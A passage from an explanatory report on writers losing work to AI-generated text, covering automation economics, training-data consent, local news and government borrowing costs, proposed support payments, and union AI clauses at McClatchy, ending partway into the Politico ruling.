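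But most of the $15 pays for checking. A language model can produce the text for cents, so a publisher that skips the checking saves nearly the whole $20. Generated text is a so-so technology mainly when mistakes matter. For sofa descriptions the saving may be real, because the shop already knows the measurements and can accept a clumsy sentence. For news, either somebody has to pay for the checking or readers have to tolerate the errors.

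The wider economy may not generate much new demand to make up for lost writing work. Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and equipment, by only about 0.55% over the next decade, according to Fortune (2026). That estimate assumes that businesses will find it profitable to automate only about 5% of tasks in the near term. The estimate may prove far too low, given how quickly models have improved. On this theory, much larger productivity gains would be better for workers in general, though not necessarily for writers.

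Acemoglu and colleagues give another reason why automation might not benefit society. Some employees earn more than they could elsewhere because the firm depends on their knowledge, and managers may automate their tasks to keep that extra money for shareholders. The firm can gain from this even if output falls, as in the last column of the table. This explanation could apply to well-paid staff writers with a strong union, but it fits freelancers on a platform poorly, because they had little bargaining power and still seem to have lost work first.

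The same paper says that markets invest too little in AI that makes workers more valuable. The economist Joshua Gans objects that he can't tell from the paper what "pro-worker AI" is. For example, the same article-drafting program may help a freelancer take on harder work or help her client do without her. Acemoglu and colleagues admit something similar when they compare an app that guides cleaners through their tasks with one that Amazon uses to control drivers. They guess that the two apps use similar technology and differ mainly in the intention behind them.

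### When displaced workers stop spending

A more dramatic argument holds that businesses as a group can damage themselves by replacing their own customers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model a sector of *N* identical firms. Each firm that automates a task saves an amount *s*, but the displaced worker then spends less on the sector's products, which costs the sector *ℓ* in sales. The firm that automated bears only its share of that loss, *ℓ*/*N*, and its rivals bear the rest. If each further task is harder to automate at a rate *k*, then between the extremes of no automation and full automation:

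share automated under competition = (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*) / *k*

share that would maximise the firms' combined profit = (*s* − *ℓ*) / *k*

In the paper's illustration, many firms compete, AI does a task for 30% of the wage, displaced workers replace 30% of their lost income, and workers spend half their income in the sector. Automating the task saves 70% of the wage, but the lost sales are 0.5 × 0.7 = 35% of it, so competing firms automate twice as much as would be best for them as a group. Better AI widens this gap, which is the opposite of what the argument about "so-so" automation would suggest.

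The argument has almost no force for writers alone, because publishers don't depend on writers' spending. If writers spend 1% of their income on newspapers and magazines, lost sales equal 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.7% of the wage. Competing publishers would then automate only about 1% more than would be best for them. The model could matter if AI displaced office workers across the whole economy at once, but payroll data to mid-2026 do not show that.

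### The writers' own texts

The arguments about borrowing, savings and spending all concern the size and timing of losses. Many writers object to how the models were trained. Developers used enormous amounts of published text, usually without asking or paying the writers, and the models now compete with them. If this was wrong, Mill's defence of fair competition may not cover it, because one side took something from the other to win.

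Acemoglu and colleagues take a middle position. They reject the view, which they say is now common in the AI industry, that creators should get nothing when machines learn from their work and may end up competing with them, but they don't claim that all training is theft. They compare the situation to the early years of online music piracy, when technology moved faster than the law and the delay hurt musicians. They also point out that few employees would willingly train an apprentice whose job is to replace them. Former Clickout staff say the company offered them roughly that role, training their own replacement.

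Defenders of training reply that human writers also learn by reading other people's work, and nobody expects a novelist to pay every author who influenced her. This is a serious point, but the comparison is weaker than it looks, because a human reader normally buys or borrows the book and then produces one person's output, while a model can supply every client in the market at once. Weidinger and colleagues noted in 2021 that a model might produce text different enough from the original to avoid infringing copyright but similar enough to replace it. They compared this to "patent-busting", in which a company sells a drug that works like a patented one without copying it exactly. Patients can benefit greatly from such drugs, so the patent comparison doesn't settle whether anyone has done wrong.

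Even if the complaint about copying is justified, it doesn't support compensation for displacement as such. The developer copied the texts, not the furniture shop that stopped hiring a writer. A developer could also train a model only on licensed and out-of-copyright text, and if that model wrote well enough, the same writers would lose the same work. The people whose texts were used in training are also not the same people who lost jobs. For example, a retired scientist with a popular blog may have contributed a lot of text and lost no work, while a beginner who never found a first client may have lost a career before publishing anything.

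Payment for training data might also differ greatly from the income a writer has lost. Suppose a content writer has published 1,000 articles of 800 words, and a developer trained a model on ten trillion words. Her share of the text is 0.000008%. If the developer paid out $1 billion in proportion to words, she would receive $80. A fairer formula might pay more for scarce or valuable writing, but it would still be based on her contribution, which may be unrelated to the $12,000 a year she has lost.

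Writers' strongest complaint may therefore be about consent. Developers used their work to train language models, which few writers could have foreseen when they published it. A writer can reasonably object to that even if she has never lost a commission, and paying her for lost commissions would not answer the objection.

### What readers gain

Readers also gain and lose when publishers use generated text, and there are far more readers than writers. Readers can get articles that nobody would have paid a person to write, such as reports on the earnings of small companies or translations into languages with few readers. Weidinger and colleagues expected easier access to educational and creative material to be a major benefit.

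No study appears to have measured how much readers gain from generated articles. Most online articles are free, so their price doesn't measure their value. Doubling the number of articles about cleaning suede sofas probably helps very few people, because one good article is enough.

Errors are easier to count, and the audit of US newspapers found far more of them in generated articles. Each reader usually loses very little, but the losses can add up. If an article has 10,000 readers and its mistakes cost them an average of one cent each in wasted time or bad decisions, they lose $100 in total, more than the $85 the publisher saved in the earlier example. The publisher has little reason to consider these losses because it doesn't pay for them.

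### What towns lose

The closure of a local newspaper can hurt even taxpayers who never read it, because officials may behave better when they expect a reporter to find out what they have done. In *Financing dies in darkness*, Gao, Lee and Murphy (2020) looked for this effect in the interest that US local governments pay on their bonds. If nobody is watching the budget after a newspaper closes, lenders may expect more waste and ask for a higher rate.

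They found that the rate on new bonds rose by 5.5 basis points (0.055 percentage points) after a newspaper closed, and by 10.6 basis points for bonds that a government repays from a specific project, such as a toll road. On an average issue of $65 million over about ten years, a rise of 5.5 basis points would cost about $360,000, and a rise of ten would cost roughly $650,000.

Newspapers often close in places with failing economies, and those places would pay more to borrow anyway. To account for this, the researchers compared each county that lost a newspaper with a neighbour of similar population that had its own, and the gap in borrowing rates still widened by 7.3 basis points. In counties with few newspapers, a closure raised rates by 10.3 basis points, while in counties with many it had no significant effect. The researchers also used the spread of Craigslist, a website that took classified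 advertising from newspapers at different times in different places. Closures linked to its arrival raised rates by four to six basis points. Together, these checks make it fairly convincing that the closures themselves caused the increase.

Gao and colleagues also found signs of the waste that lenders feared. After a newspaper closed, local governments employed about four more people per 1,000 residents and more often sold bonds through private negotiation, which tends to cost more than competitive bidding. Heavy internet use in a state did not noticeably reduce the damage.

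Bell, California, shows how this can happen. The city manager of this poor city of about 36,000 people was earning $787,637 a year when the Los Angeles Times exposed the arrangement in 2010. Officials had approved the raises at public meetings that reporters rarely covered, according to Rebuild Local News' *Local News Shortage Leads to $1.1 Billion in Extra Borrowing Costs*.

That campaign group estimates the extra interest at $1.1 billion a year across the US, or about $38 for each household in a county without a newspaper. The group wants subsidies for local news, and its estimate is rough. It applies an average increase of 8.6 basis points to all the bonds it attributes to such counties, and it assumes that borrowing is proportional to population. Some of the extra interest is also income for lenders, so not all of it is a loss to society. More importantly, the group's list of counties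 relies on newspaper data from about a decade ago, so language models did not cause whatever those counties are losing.

The research is still relevant to publishers today. The union says McClatchy's paper in Tacoma no longer has a reporter dedicated to city hall. Because the paper hasn't closed, the effect on borrowing is probably smaller than in the study, and other outlets may cover some of the same meetings. But generated articles make it cheap to keep a newspaper going after most of its reporters have left. A count of closures would leave out a town whose paper still appears every day but sends no one to council meetings.

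AI could also help to fill the gap. *Participatory Journalism and Its Potential in AI-Assisted Local News*, an essay from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a Michigan radio station that uses software to turn videos of council meetings into searchable transcripts, so reporters can check many more meetings than they could attend. The essay also warns that reporters may miss whatever they didn't think to search for, and that officials may feel less closely watched when no reporter is in the room. Local papers' old coverage often favoured wealthy areas and treated poor ones mainly as places where crimes happen, so residents of poor areas had less to lose.

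Higher borrowing costs and worse government are losses to residents, and a reporter's salary never reflected the full value of preventing them. A publisher that compares the salary with the subscriptions and advertising a reporter brings in leaves these losses out, though they belong in a total for society. They also need a different remedy from the reporter's own loss. Paying a dismissed reporter $12,000 a year might make up for her lost income, but there would still be no one to report on council meetings.

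## What support payments have been proposed for displaced writers, and would they reach them?

Most proposals to support people who lose work to AI cover workers in general rather than writers, and rely on the person having had at least one of a salary, an employer and a last day at work. A dismissed reporter had all three, so a payment is easy to design, and most of the proposals would help many of the staff McClatchy laid off in September 2026. But most US writers and authors are self-employed, and a freelancer whose clients stop commissioning articles would get little or nothing from most of the schemes. None of the US bills discussed here had become law by early December 2026.

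### Unemployment insurance

In the US, employers pay for unemployment insurance through a payroll tax, and the states run it. A dismissed employee typically receives about half of her old wage, up to a state maximum, for up to 26 weeks. Nobody pays the tax on freelancers' fees, so freelancers normally can't claim benefits.

Congress made an exception during the pandemic by creating Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, which used federal money to pay self-employed people who couldn't work because of Covid. The program ran from March 2020 to September 2021. States based the weekly benefit on the claimant's earlier income but paid at least half the state's average benefit. Congress added $600 a week at first and $300 a week later.

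The programme proved that a government can pay freelancers quickly, but it had two problems that matter for writers. First, someone who had made $40,000 from freelance articles and $5,000 from a part-time job often had to claim ordinary unemployment insurance, which counted only the $5,000. Congress later offered such people an extra $100 a week. Second, the programme was open to fraud, because states at first had to take claimants' word for their earlier work and why it had stopped. The Government Accountability Office later estimated that fraud across all the pandemic unemployment programmes cost between $100 billion and $135 billion.

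In July 2025, Senator Ron Wyden and six colleagues proposed a permanent scheme for the self-employed in the *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act* (US Congress, 2025). The Senate referred the bill to its Finance Committee. The bill would create a federal "Jobseeker Allowance" for unemployed people outside the ordinary unemployment insurance system, including self-employed workers and people entering the labour force, according to a summary from the Office of Senator Bennet (2025). This is one of the few proposals that could help a beginner who has never found a client. It would be less useful to an established freelancer who has lost two of her five clients, because she is still working.

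Wyden introduced another bill, the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, on 23 October 2026. It would set federal minimum standards for unemployment benefits and cover more kinds of workers, according to *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026). Benefits could last 52 weeks if the unemployment rate reached 8.5%. Job losses among writers alone could not trigger that extension, because the national unemployment rate would rise by less than 0.1 percentage points even if all 140,300 US writers and authors lost all their work.

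The NO BOSS Act, a bill from Senators James Lankford and Chris Coons, would let people keep their unemployment benefits while working full-time to start a business, according to *Lankford, Coons Introduce Bill to Help Unemployed Workers Start Small Businesses*, from the Office of Senator Lankford. A dismissed staff writer could use the benefits to set up as a freelancer. A freelancer who had already lost her clients would have no benefits to keep and would face more competition from former staff writers.

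In *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (2026), the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez proposes that unions run unemployment benefits and retraining, arguing that this would both rebuild the safety net and bring workers into contact with unions. Denmark's unemployment funds, which grew out of its unions, admit self-employed members, but these members usually have to close their business before they can claim. A freelance writer might be reluctant to close a business that one good client could revive.

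British freelancers can apply for Universal Credit, a means-tested benefit that does not depend on why their income is low. But after a year of self-employment, the government generally assumes that a claimant earns at least the minimum wage for the hours it expects her to work. For a 35-hour week in 2026, that is about £23,000 a year before tax. A writer whose income falls from £20,000 to £12,000 may get no extra help, because the government already treated her as earning more than either amount. The median British freelance journalist earned £17,500 in the 2023 survey, so this rule could affect many of them.

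### Assistance modelled on trade policy

The US has already tried supporting workers who lost their jobs because of foreign trade. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, a group of workers, a union or an employer could ask the Labor Department to investigate a layoff. If officials found that imports or moving work abroad had contributed significantly, the workers could get taxpayer-funded retraining and extra months of income support. The department stopped certifying new groups when the programme's authority lapsed in July 2022.

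Anthropic included an AI equivalent of trade adjustment assistance in a list of policy ideas it published in October 2025, without endorsing every idea. Such a programme could suit the editor and three writers whom G/O Media replaced with automatic translations, provided it covered people on yearly contracts. It would work badly at McClatchy, where an official would have to separate the effect of AI from debt and falling subscriptions. Trade investigators could consult import figures and customer surveys, but no comparable statistics show how much of a newspaper's text a machine wrote. Such statistics could also miss a publisher that lost its readers to AI search but didn't use AI itself.

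Freelancers would have a more basic difficulty, because the trade programme certified groups of workers at a firm, and a content writer with five clients does not belong to any client's workforce. Unless the rules changed, nobody could file a petition for her.

### Wage insurance

Wage insurance pays part of the gap when a displaced worker takes a job at a lower wage. The trade programme offered it to workers aged 50 and over whose new jobs paid less than $50,000 a year. It covered up to half the gap for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000.

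Suppose a staff writer earning $45,000 loses her job and finds another at $33,000. She would receive half the $12,000 gap, or $6,000 a year. Two full years would come to $12,000, but the limit would stop the payments partway through the second year.

| | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wage | $33,000 | $33,000 | $33,000 |
| Wage insurance | $6,000 | $4,000 | $0 |
| Total income | **$39,000** | **$37,000** | **$33,000** |

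She still loses $14,000 over the two years and the full $12,000 every year after that. The insurance gives her time to adjust or look for a better job but does not restore her old standard of living.

The age limit allowed Hyman, Kovak and Leive to test the payments' effect. Workers just under and just over 50 had similar prospects and could all get retraining and extended unemployment benefits, but only the older ones could claim wage insurance. The researchers compared the two groups' jobs and earnings in US Census Bureau records. Workers eligible for wage insurance were more likely to have a job during the first two years and earned more in total over the longer term, mainly because they spent less time out of work.

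On average, the earlier return to work more than made up for any losses from people rushing into unsuitable jobs. The NBER's *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* explains that wage insurance might encourage this and leave people stuck on low pay when the payments end.

*Wage Insurance*, the researchers' article for the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics, reports that the programme also saved the government money, because workers collected fewer other benefits and paid more tax. This is plausible for the staff writer in the example. At half her old wage, her unemployment benefits would be about $433 a week. If wage insurance got her back to work 13 weeks sooner, the government would save about $5,600 in those benefits, nearly enough to cover the first year's wage insurance payments before counting any extra tax.

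The study is good evidence about 50-year-olds who lost jobs to foreign competition. Its results may not apply to a 24-year-old who can't get a first job in publishing, because she has no previous wage to insure. The effects could also be weaker if AI reduced hiring across many office occupations at once, because a subsidy for taking a lower-paid job helps only people who can find one. Robert Litan proposes a broader "transition insurance", with cost estimates, in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, but no country has yet tested such insurance on people displaced by AI.

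### Writers paid by the article

Now suppose a freelancer also earns $45,000 a year, from five clients who each buy 60 articles at $150 apiece. One client switches to a chatbot and stops buying, which costs her $9,000. Another cuts its order to 40 articles, which costs her $3,000. Her income falls to $33,000, the same as the staff writer's.

A freelance writer who gets less work from two of her five clients probably cannot claim wage insurance under rules like those of the trade programme. No employer dismissed her, so she has no date of job loss, and she has no new job whose wage an official could compare with the old one. The two clients may never have told her why they bought less. She isn't unemployed either, because the other three still send her work.

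A government could instead insure her yearly income, using tax returns to work out her average over the past three years and paying half of any fall below it. On an average of $45,000, she would get $6,000, the same as the staff writer. The government would not need to identify a lost job, but it would also cover losses unrelated to displacement. A writer whose income alternated between $55,000 and $35,000 would average about $45,000 and collect roughly $5,000 every second year, even if nothing had changed in her market. A writer with the same average who chose to take a year off would receive $22,500.

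Officials could limit such claims by requiring a lasting fall in income or evidence that the writer was still seeking work. Both would help, but a two-year income test would delay payment until long after she needed the money. Farmers in some countries have insurance against bad years, so it is possible to insure an irregular income. It is harder than insuring wages, though, because a freelancer has far more control over how much she works than an employee has over whether the company keeps her.

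### Retraining

Retraining has a mixed record, even for people who qualify for it. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, in *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?*, note that unemployment benefits replace about half of the hardest-hit workers' lost earnings, but only for around six months. Retraining could in principle reduce the losses that continue after that. In 2005, the same economists estimated that a year of community college raised displaced workers' long-term earnings by about 9% for men and 13% for women. Most of the gain came from technical and quantitative courses, while other courses added little or nothing.

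For a writer now earning $33,000, a 13% gain would be about $4,300 a year, roughly a third of the income she has lost. She would also have to support herself for a year while she studied.

Later evidence on the trade programme is more encouraging for the first few years. Hyman (2018) compared workers whose cases happened to go to lenient officials with those whose cases went to strict ones. Acceptance into the programme raised earnings by about $50,000 in total over ten years, but the yearly advantage had disappeared by the end. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) also found, in Virginia, that wage insurance and the programme's training might have similar long-run effects. If so, many displaced people would do as well by taking a job with a temporary wage top-up as by going back to college.

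Writers also struggle to choose what to learn, since demand for beginners on freelance platforms fell even in skills that AI complements. Senator Mark Kelly's September 2026 bill would instead pay for routes into jobs that depend on "human judgment, trust, physical presence" and relationships, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026). A copywriter might do well in such a job, but nobody has tested how many writers would want one or what they would earn.

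Freelancers can get some public training, but the federal funds for displaced workers are hard for them to use. Those funds cover self-employed people who are unemployed because of a natural disaster or general economic conditions in their community. A writer in Ohio who loses a client in California to a chatbot fits neither description well.

### Ireland's basic income for artists

Ireland pays some artists a weekly income without requiring them to show any loss. The scheme began as a pilot that paid 2,000 people €325 a week, or about €16,900 a year, from 2022 to 2025. According to the Government of Ireland, more than 9,000 people applied and over 8,200 were eligible. The government chose recipients at random, so an eligible applicant had about a one in four chance of being selected. Some of the others joined a control group, whose members received two weeks' payment a year for answering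 the same surveys as the recipients.

Recipients were selected at random, which makes the results unusually reliable. The Government of Ireland's *Basic Income for the Arts* reports that after two years, recipients were spending 11 more hours a week on their creative work than the control group and were less likely to suffer from anxiety and depression. The payments did not change the price of commissions, so there is no sign that clients took advantage of them to pay artists less.

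By the end of the pilot, recipients' average monthly income from the arts had risen by more than €500, and their income from other work had fallen by about €280. The government's cost-benefit analysis estimated a return of €1.39 for every euro of public money, after tax and savings on other benefits. But the Government of Ireland's *Basic Income for the Arts pilot produced over €100 million* shows that nearly €80 million of the total benefit was the estimated value of better psychological wellbeing, and excluding this lowers the return to about €0.28 per euro.

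The lower figure understates the payments' value, because the analysis counts them as a public cost but not as a benefit to the artists. Much of the cash's value to them is presumably counted under wellbeing. Still, the €1.39 depends heavily on how economists convert answers about anxiety and life satisfaction into euros, and a sceptic could reasonably choose a much lower number.

The Government of Ireland's *Basic Income for the Arts Pilot Scheme* (2022) would have excluded most of the writers who have lost work to chatbots. It accepted novelists, poets and some non-fiction writers, but listed journalists, copy-editors and translators as ineligible, and ruled out technical manuals and advertising copy. A journalist who also wrote poetry could apply as a poet.

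The government has now made the scheme permanent, with 2,000 places at the same weekly rate. Recipients are paid for three years and cannot receive support in the next three-year round. The Government of Ireland's *Basic Income for the Arts Scheme 2026-2029 Guidelines for Application* doesn't mention journalism. It limits the scheme to professional artists, who must supply three proofs of their artistic practice. Membership of the Irish Writers Union counts as one proof, but no journalists' union is listed. Invoices do not count, according to the Government of Ireland's *Basic Income for the Arts Scheme 2026* (2026), and an invoice may be the only record a content writer has of a job.

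*Successful applicants to Basic Income for the Arts scheme will be contacted* (Tabachnikoff, 2026) reports that the first group, up to 750 people, was due to hear in October 2026. A second group heard in November. Payments are due to start before the end of the year, backdated to September. A novelist who used to live on copywriting could benefit a great deal, since the government applies no means test. Someone who only writes product descriptions would almost certainly get nothing.

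### Taxes on AI companies and payments to the public

Some proposals would take money from AI companies and spend it on workers or distribute it to everyone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in May 2025 that each time somebody used a model, the government might take perhaps 3% of the revenue and redistribute it. Members of Congress turned similar ideas into bills in 2026.

Representative Greg Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act, introduced on 7 August, would tax large AI companies on their revenue from AI or the value of the tokens they sell, whichever is higher. Tokens are the word fragments that companies count to measure how much a model is used. According to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Representative Greg Casar, 2026), the tax would pay for new jobs in areas such as housing, child care and elder care, and its rate would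 rise with unemployment.

A displaced freelancer could presumably apply for one of those jobs without proving what had happened to her old work. The bill's examples don't include writing, though the US government's Federal Writers' Project employed more than 6,000 people at its peak in the 1930s. Evaluations in several countries have found that large public employment programmes are the least cost-effective way to help the unemployed, and that help with finding a job is the most. Public jobs may still be worth the cost if private employers aren't hiring.

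The tax would raise money but do little to protect writing jobs, although Casar's office also expects it to save jobs by making automation less attractive. If generating an article costs five cents, a 10% tax adds only half a cent, while replacing a $100 article can save the publisher $85. The tax would have to be many thousands of percent to change the publisher's decision.

Kelly's bill, the Make AI Work for Americans Act, would tax digital advertising, the use of AI and the "excess profits" of AI firms. The Treasury would start the fund with $30 billion, to be repaid over time. Some of the money would raise unemployment benefits to at least 75% of a worker's old wage for 26 weeks. The bill had no co-sponsors when Roll Call reported on it in September, and Kelly's office did not say how much the taxes would raise.

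Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in June that AI companies with annual sales above $200 million give half their stock to a public fund. McNeal (2026), in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*, puts the fund at about $7 trillion, with a first annual dividend of 5%. That would be $350 billion, or about $1,000 for each person in the US. The payment would shrink if the companies' share prices fell, either because investors lost confidence in AI or because the plan itself made the companies less valuable.

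Everyone would get the dividend, including freelancers who had lost work, beginners who had never had any and shareholders who had gained from AI. It would therefore be easy to administer but expensive for the help it gives each person. The table compares the staff writer, assumed to be out of work for 26 weeks before she finds the $33,000 job, with the freelancer whose income falls by the same amount.

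| Payment | Staff writer | Freelancer who keeps some clients |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment benefit at 75% of old wage, 26 weeks | $16,875 | $0 under ordinary eligibility rules |
| Wage insurance, first year in new job | $6,000 | $0 |
| Dividend, per year | about $1,000 | about $1,000 |

The dividend would replace about 8% of the freelancer's lost $12,000. A basic income large enough to replace all of it would cost roughly $4 trillion a year if paid to everyone in the US. Higher taxes could recover some of the money from people who don't need it, and supporters want a basic income for many reasons besides helping displaced writers, but it would be a very indirect way to help those writers.

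### Payments for training data

AI companies already pay some owners of text, but these payments go to whoever holds the copyright, whether or not they have lost work. The copyright holder is often a publisher, since US employers normally own what their staff write and many freelance contracts transfer all rights. News Corp's 2024 deal with OpenAI, reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, paid the company, which could use the money to hire reporters or to pay shareholders.

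In *New York Times v. Tasini* (2001), the US Supreme Court ruled that publishers needed freelancers' permission to put their articles into electronic databases. Many publishers responded by asking for those rights in every new contract, usually without paying more. Publishers could respond the same way to a rule that AI companies must pay for text, unless the rule guaranteed writers a share of the payments.

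Book authors have a stronger position because they usually keep their copyright. In 2024, HarperCollins offered authors $2,500 a title for a three-year licence to train an AI model on certain non-fiction books, with an equal amount for the publisher. Authors could refuse. The payment did not depend on whether an author had lost work.

The largest payment so far is Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors and publishers over pirated books, which received final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*. It covers about 480,000 books, at roughly $3,100 per book before legal costs. For many books, the author and publisher split this equally, so each gets about $1,550. The judge had ruled that training on books could be fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic would therefore have owed none of this money if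 it had bought the books.

The settlement covered only books with an ISBN or Amazon number and a timely US copyright registration, so a content writer who had published only blog posts and product descriptions got no payment.

A collective levy might spread the money more widely. Several European countries charge manufacturers or importers a levy on devices that people use to copy texts and music, and collecting societies divide the proceeds among authors and other rights holders. A government could put a similar levy on AI services without having to negotiate with every writer or trace which text had influenced which answer. In Britain, the Copyright Licensing Agency announced in 2025 that it was developing a collective licence for AI training, under which a writers' society would distribute the authors' share.

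Even a generous levy would pay writers for what they have already published. Collecting societies need records of who wrote what, so writers with magazine bylines would find it much easier to claim than people who wrote unsigned web pages.

### Cost, proof and other displaced workers

Supporting displaced writers alone would be cheap. The US has about 91,000 self-employed writers and authors. If each lost $12,000 a year and the government paid half, it would cost about $550 million a year, less than 2% of Kelly's proposed $30 billion starting fund. Covering everyone else with an equally good claim, such as translators, illustrators and customer service staff, would be expensive. Wage insurance may pay for itself when employees return to work sooner, but there is no reason to expect the same for freelancers who never stopped working.

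There is also a political case for compensating displaced writers for some of their losses. The Hamilton Project estimated that a long-serving worker who is displaced typically loses about $220,000 by retirement. It argued that such workers have good reason to oppose changes that benefit most people unless they are insured against the losses. Few freelance writers lose that much, but they have the same reason to oppose AI if others gain at their expense.

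Requiring proof that AI caused a loss would keep costs down by turning many people away, including some whom AI did displace. It would also give employers reasons to deny AI's role, such as avoiding a tax, or to exaggerate it so that their staff qualified for help. Freelancers would need evidence from former clients, who would have no reason to provide it.

Such a test would also treat similar people differently. A video editor whose job the Associated Press moved to India and a reporter whose newspaper lost its advertisers need income as much as a writer replaced by a chatbot. Helping only the writer would be hard to defend unless the payment was compensation for a wrong, and losing a client to a chatbot usually isn't one.

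The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* recommends strengthening support for people who lose a job "for any reason". This is a good answer to the problems of proof and fairness. Officials would only have to confirm that someone had lost a job, and the support would already be in place if AI displaced many more people. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty about the speed of job losses does not justify waiting.

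Support that covers any cause of lost income costs more than support limited to one cause, and it still misses most freelancers if claimants must first lose a job. An allowance for the self-employed that shrinks gradually as they earn more, for example, could reach them, because a writer could claim it while she still had some clients. Governments could still tax AI companies to pay for it, since a writer would not have to prove that one of those companies had caused her to lose work.

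## Can contracts and laws limit the replacement of writers?

Support payments help writers only after they lose work. Unions and legislators have also tried to stop employers from replacing writers with AI, or at least to make them disclose it. The clearest test so far is at McClatchy. On 29 June 2026, unions representing 52 journalists at the Idaho Statesman and four Washington papers announced a three-year contract that bars the company from using AI to replace staff, according to KNKX's *Pacific Northwest newspapers secure contract with McClatchy* (2026). Some reports date the ratification to July. Less than eleven weeks after the announcement, McClatchy laid off about a third of those journalists.

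### What newsroom contracts require

AI clauses differ between newsrooms, and few contracts contain every type. Severance clauses are much older and apply whatever the reason for a layoff.

| Clause | What the employer must do | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | Tell the union before introducing a tool, and sometimes bargain over it | Introduce the tool afterwards |
| No replacement | Keep AI from taking over union members' jobs | Cut jobs for other reasons and drop the work |
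| Byline control | Let reporters remove their names from AI-assisted stories | Publish the stories without those names |
| Human review | Have a person check generated text | Produce the text with far fewer hours of work |
| Severance | Pay the people it dismisses | Dismiss them |

Mills Rodrigo reports that the notice period for new technology is normally 30 days. Staff at the Sacramento Bee instead found out about the content scaling agent when an editor asked a reporter to check an AI summary of the reporter's own story. With proper notice, the union could have negotiated over bylines and checking before the first rewritten story appeared, but it probably couldn't have vetoed the software.

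Salish Current's *Bellingham Herald union members ratify new contract after strike* (2026) lists the contract's terms for McClatchy's Washington and Idaho papers. McClatchy cannot use AI to replace staff, cut their pay or reduce their hours. AI cannot do union members' work without their direct control, and a person must review anything it generates before publication. The company must tell readers when it uses AI, and it cannot discipline a journalist for a chatbot's mistake. The union did less well on pay, and its Washington chair, Kristine Sherred, said the raises were too low for the local cost of living. McClatchy may have found the AI terms easier to concede because they may never cost it anything, unlike a raise, which costs money immediately.

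Small changes in wording can greatly affect what a contract covers. Columbia Journalism Review's *The Fight over AI at McClatchy* (2026) reports that McClatchy tried during the negotiations to limit the human-review clause to content that AI had "substantially" created. Under that wording, an article that a reporter had half written might have needed no review.

Even a strict clause requiring human review might not prevent mistakes. The Stranger describes an AI-compiled list in which the Idaho Statesman wrongly reported that a Boise brewery was closing, although editors usually checked such lists. The co-owner said sales had since been down by 20 to 50%, depending on the month, but the brewery had announced a closure that January before changing its plans, which may have put off some customers. A review clause also preserves little work for writers. If an article takes four hours to write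 and a generated one takes half an hour to check, the clause preserves an eighth of the hours.

Byline clauses protect a reporter's reputation but not their job. Staff at the Centre Daily Times in Pennsylvania unionised in August 2026 and won the right to withhold their bylines from AI-assisted stories. A month later, the paper lost three of its five news reporters, according to the NewsGuild-CWA.

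Severance is more dependable, because nobody has to prove why the layoff happened. The Salt Lake Tribune contract posted by the Denver Newspaper Guild (2025) has separate articles on staff reductions and severance. If a contract gave two weeks' pay for each year of service, a reporter who had earned $52,000 a year for ten years would leave with $20,000. The publisher would recover that in saved salary within 20 weeks, so severance will rarely prevent a layoff.

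### What a union has to prove

The Sacramento Bee's contract says that introducing AI cannot directly lead to layoffs. Ariane Lange, an investigative reporter there, told the Columbia Journalism Review that "directly" leaves a lot of wiggle room.

Suppose a newspaper installs software that writes its business briefs and a week later dismisses the two people who used to write them. The union would have a good chance of successfully contesting those layoffs because the software led directly to them. It would have a poor chance if the software helped all 20 reporters write faster, the budget shrank six months later, and the publisher dropped two people because the other 18 could fill the pages. AI would have made that cut easier, but a manager could truthfully say that the budget caused it. The union would also have a poor chance if a publisher laid off reporters to pay for AI products that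 do none of their work.

In US arbitration, a union that says an employer has broken a contract normally has to prove it. Here the union would need to show that AI, rather than a separate business decision, caused the layoffs. The best evidence would be planning documents, which McClatchy holds. Labour law generally lets a union demand relevant information, but what McClatchy has disclosed doesn't establish whether AI was the cause.

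The Washington and Idaho clause should be easier to enforce, because it covers who does the work now as well as why people lost their jobs. Bryan Clark, a columnist whom the Idaho Statesman laid off in September, said that using AI to make up for the missing journalists would be a clear violation and that the union would go to arbitration very quickly. The union could use published articles as evidence. But the clause can't stop a publisher from abandoning the work. If a publisher stopped covering Tacoma's city hall, for example, the clause wouldn't apply because no software would have replaced the reporter.

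As of early December 2026, no union appears to have won, lost or settled a grievance over the September layoffs. The dismissed Idaho journalists' last day was 11 October, according to Local News 8's *Idaho Statesman hit by McClatchy layoffs, 10 Idaho journalists affected* (2026).

A new dispute began in December, when McClatchy told reporters at the same five papers to use the content scaling agent at least once a week to summarise their earlier stories, and said those who refused would get verbal warnings. *McClatchy forcing reporters to use AI at Wash., Idaho newspapers* (Free Speech Center, 2026) relays this news from the journalism institute Poynter. The unions call the order a breach of contract, and reporters in Boise made the same complaint in *Idaho Statesman reporters say AI mandate is a breach of contract* (Luchetta, 2026).

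The terms that Salish Current lists don't clearly settle this. The contract bans mandatory production quotas in performance reviews, and a weekly minimum looks like a quota, but a verbal warning is not a performance review. It also bars anyone from forcing members to rely on AI as a source of fact, but that may not cover a summary of a reporter's own story. The clause requiring members' direct control could help McClatchy, which might argue that reporters have to operate the tool because AI can't do their work without them.

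### The Politico ruling

Unions have won at least one important AI case, against Politico. Politico's 2024 contract required 60 days' notice and good-faith bargaining before the company introduced AI tools that would materially affect journalists' duties or could lead to layoffs. It also required human oversight of AI used in newsgathering. Politico then launched two tools without meeting those terms. One posted live summaries of political events on Politico's homepage, and the other wrote 500-word policy reports for paying subscribers.

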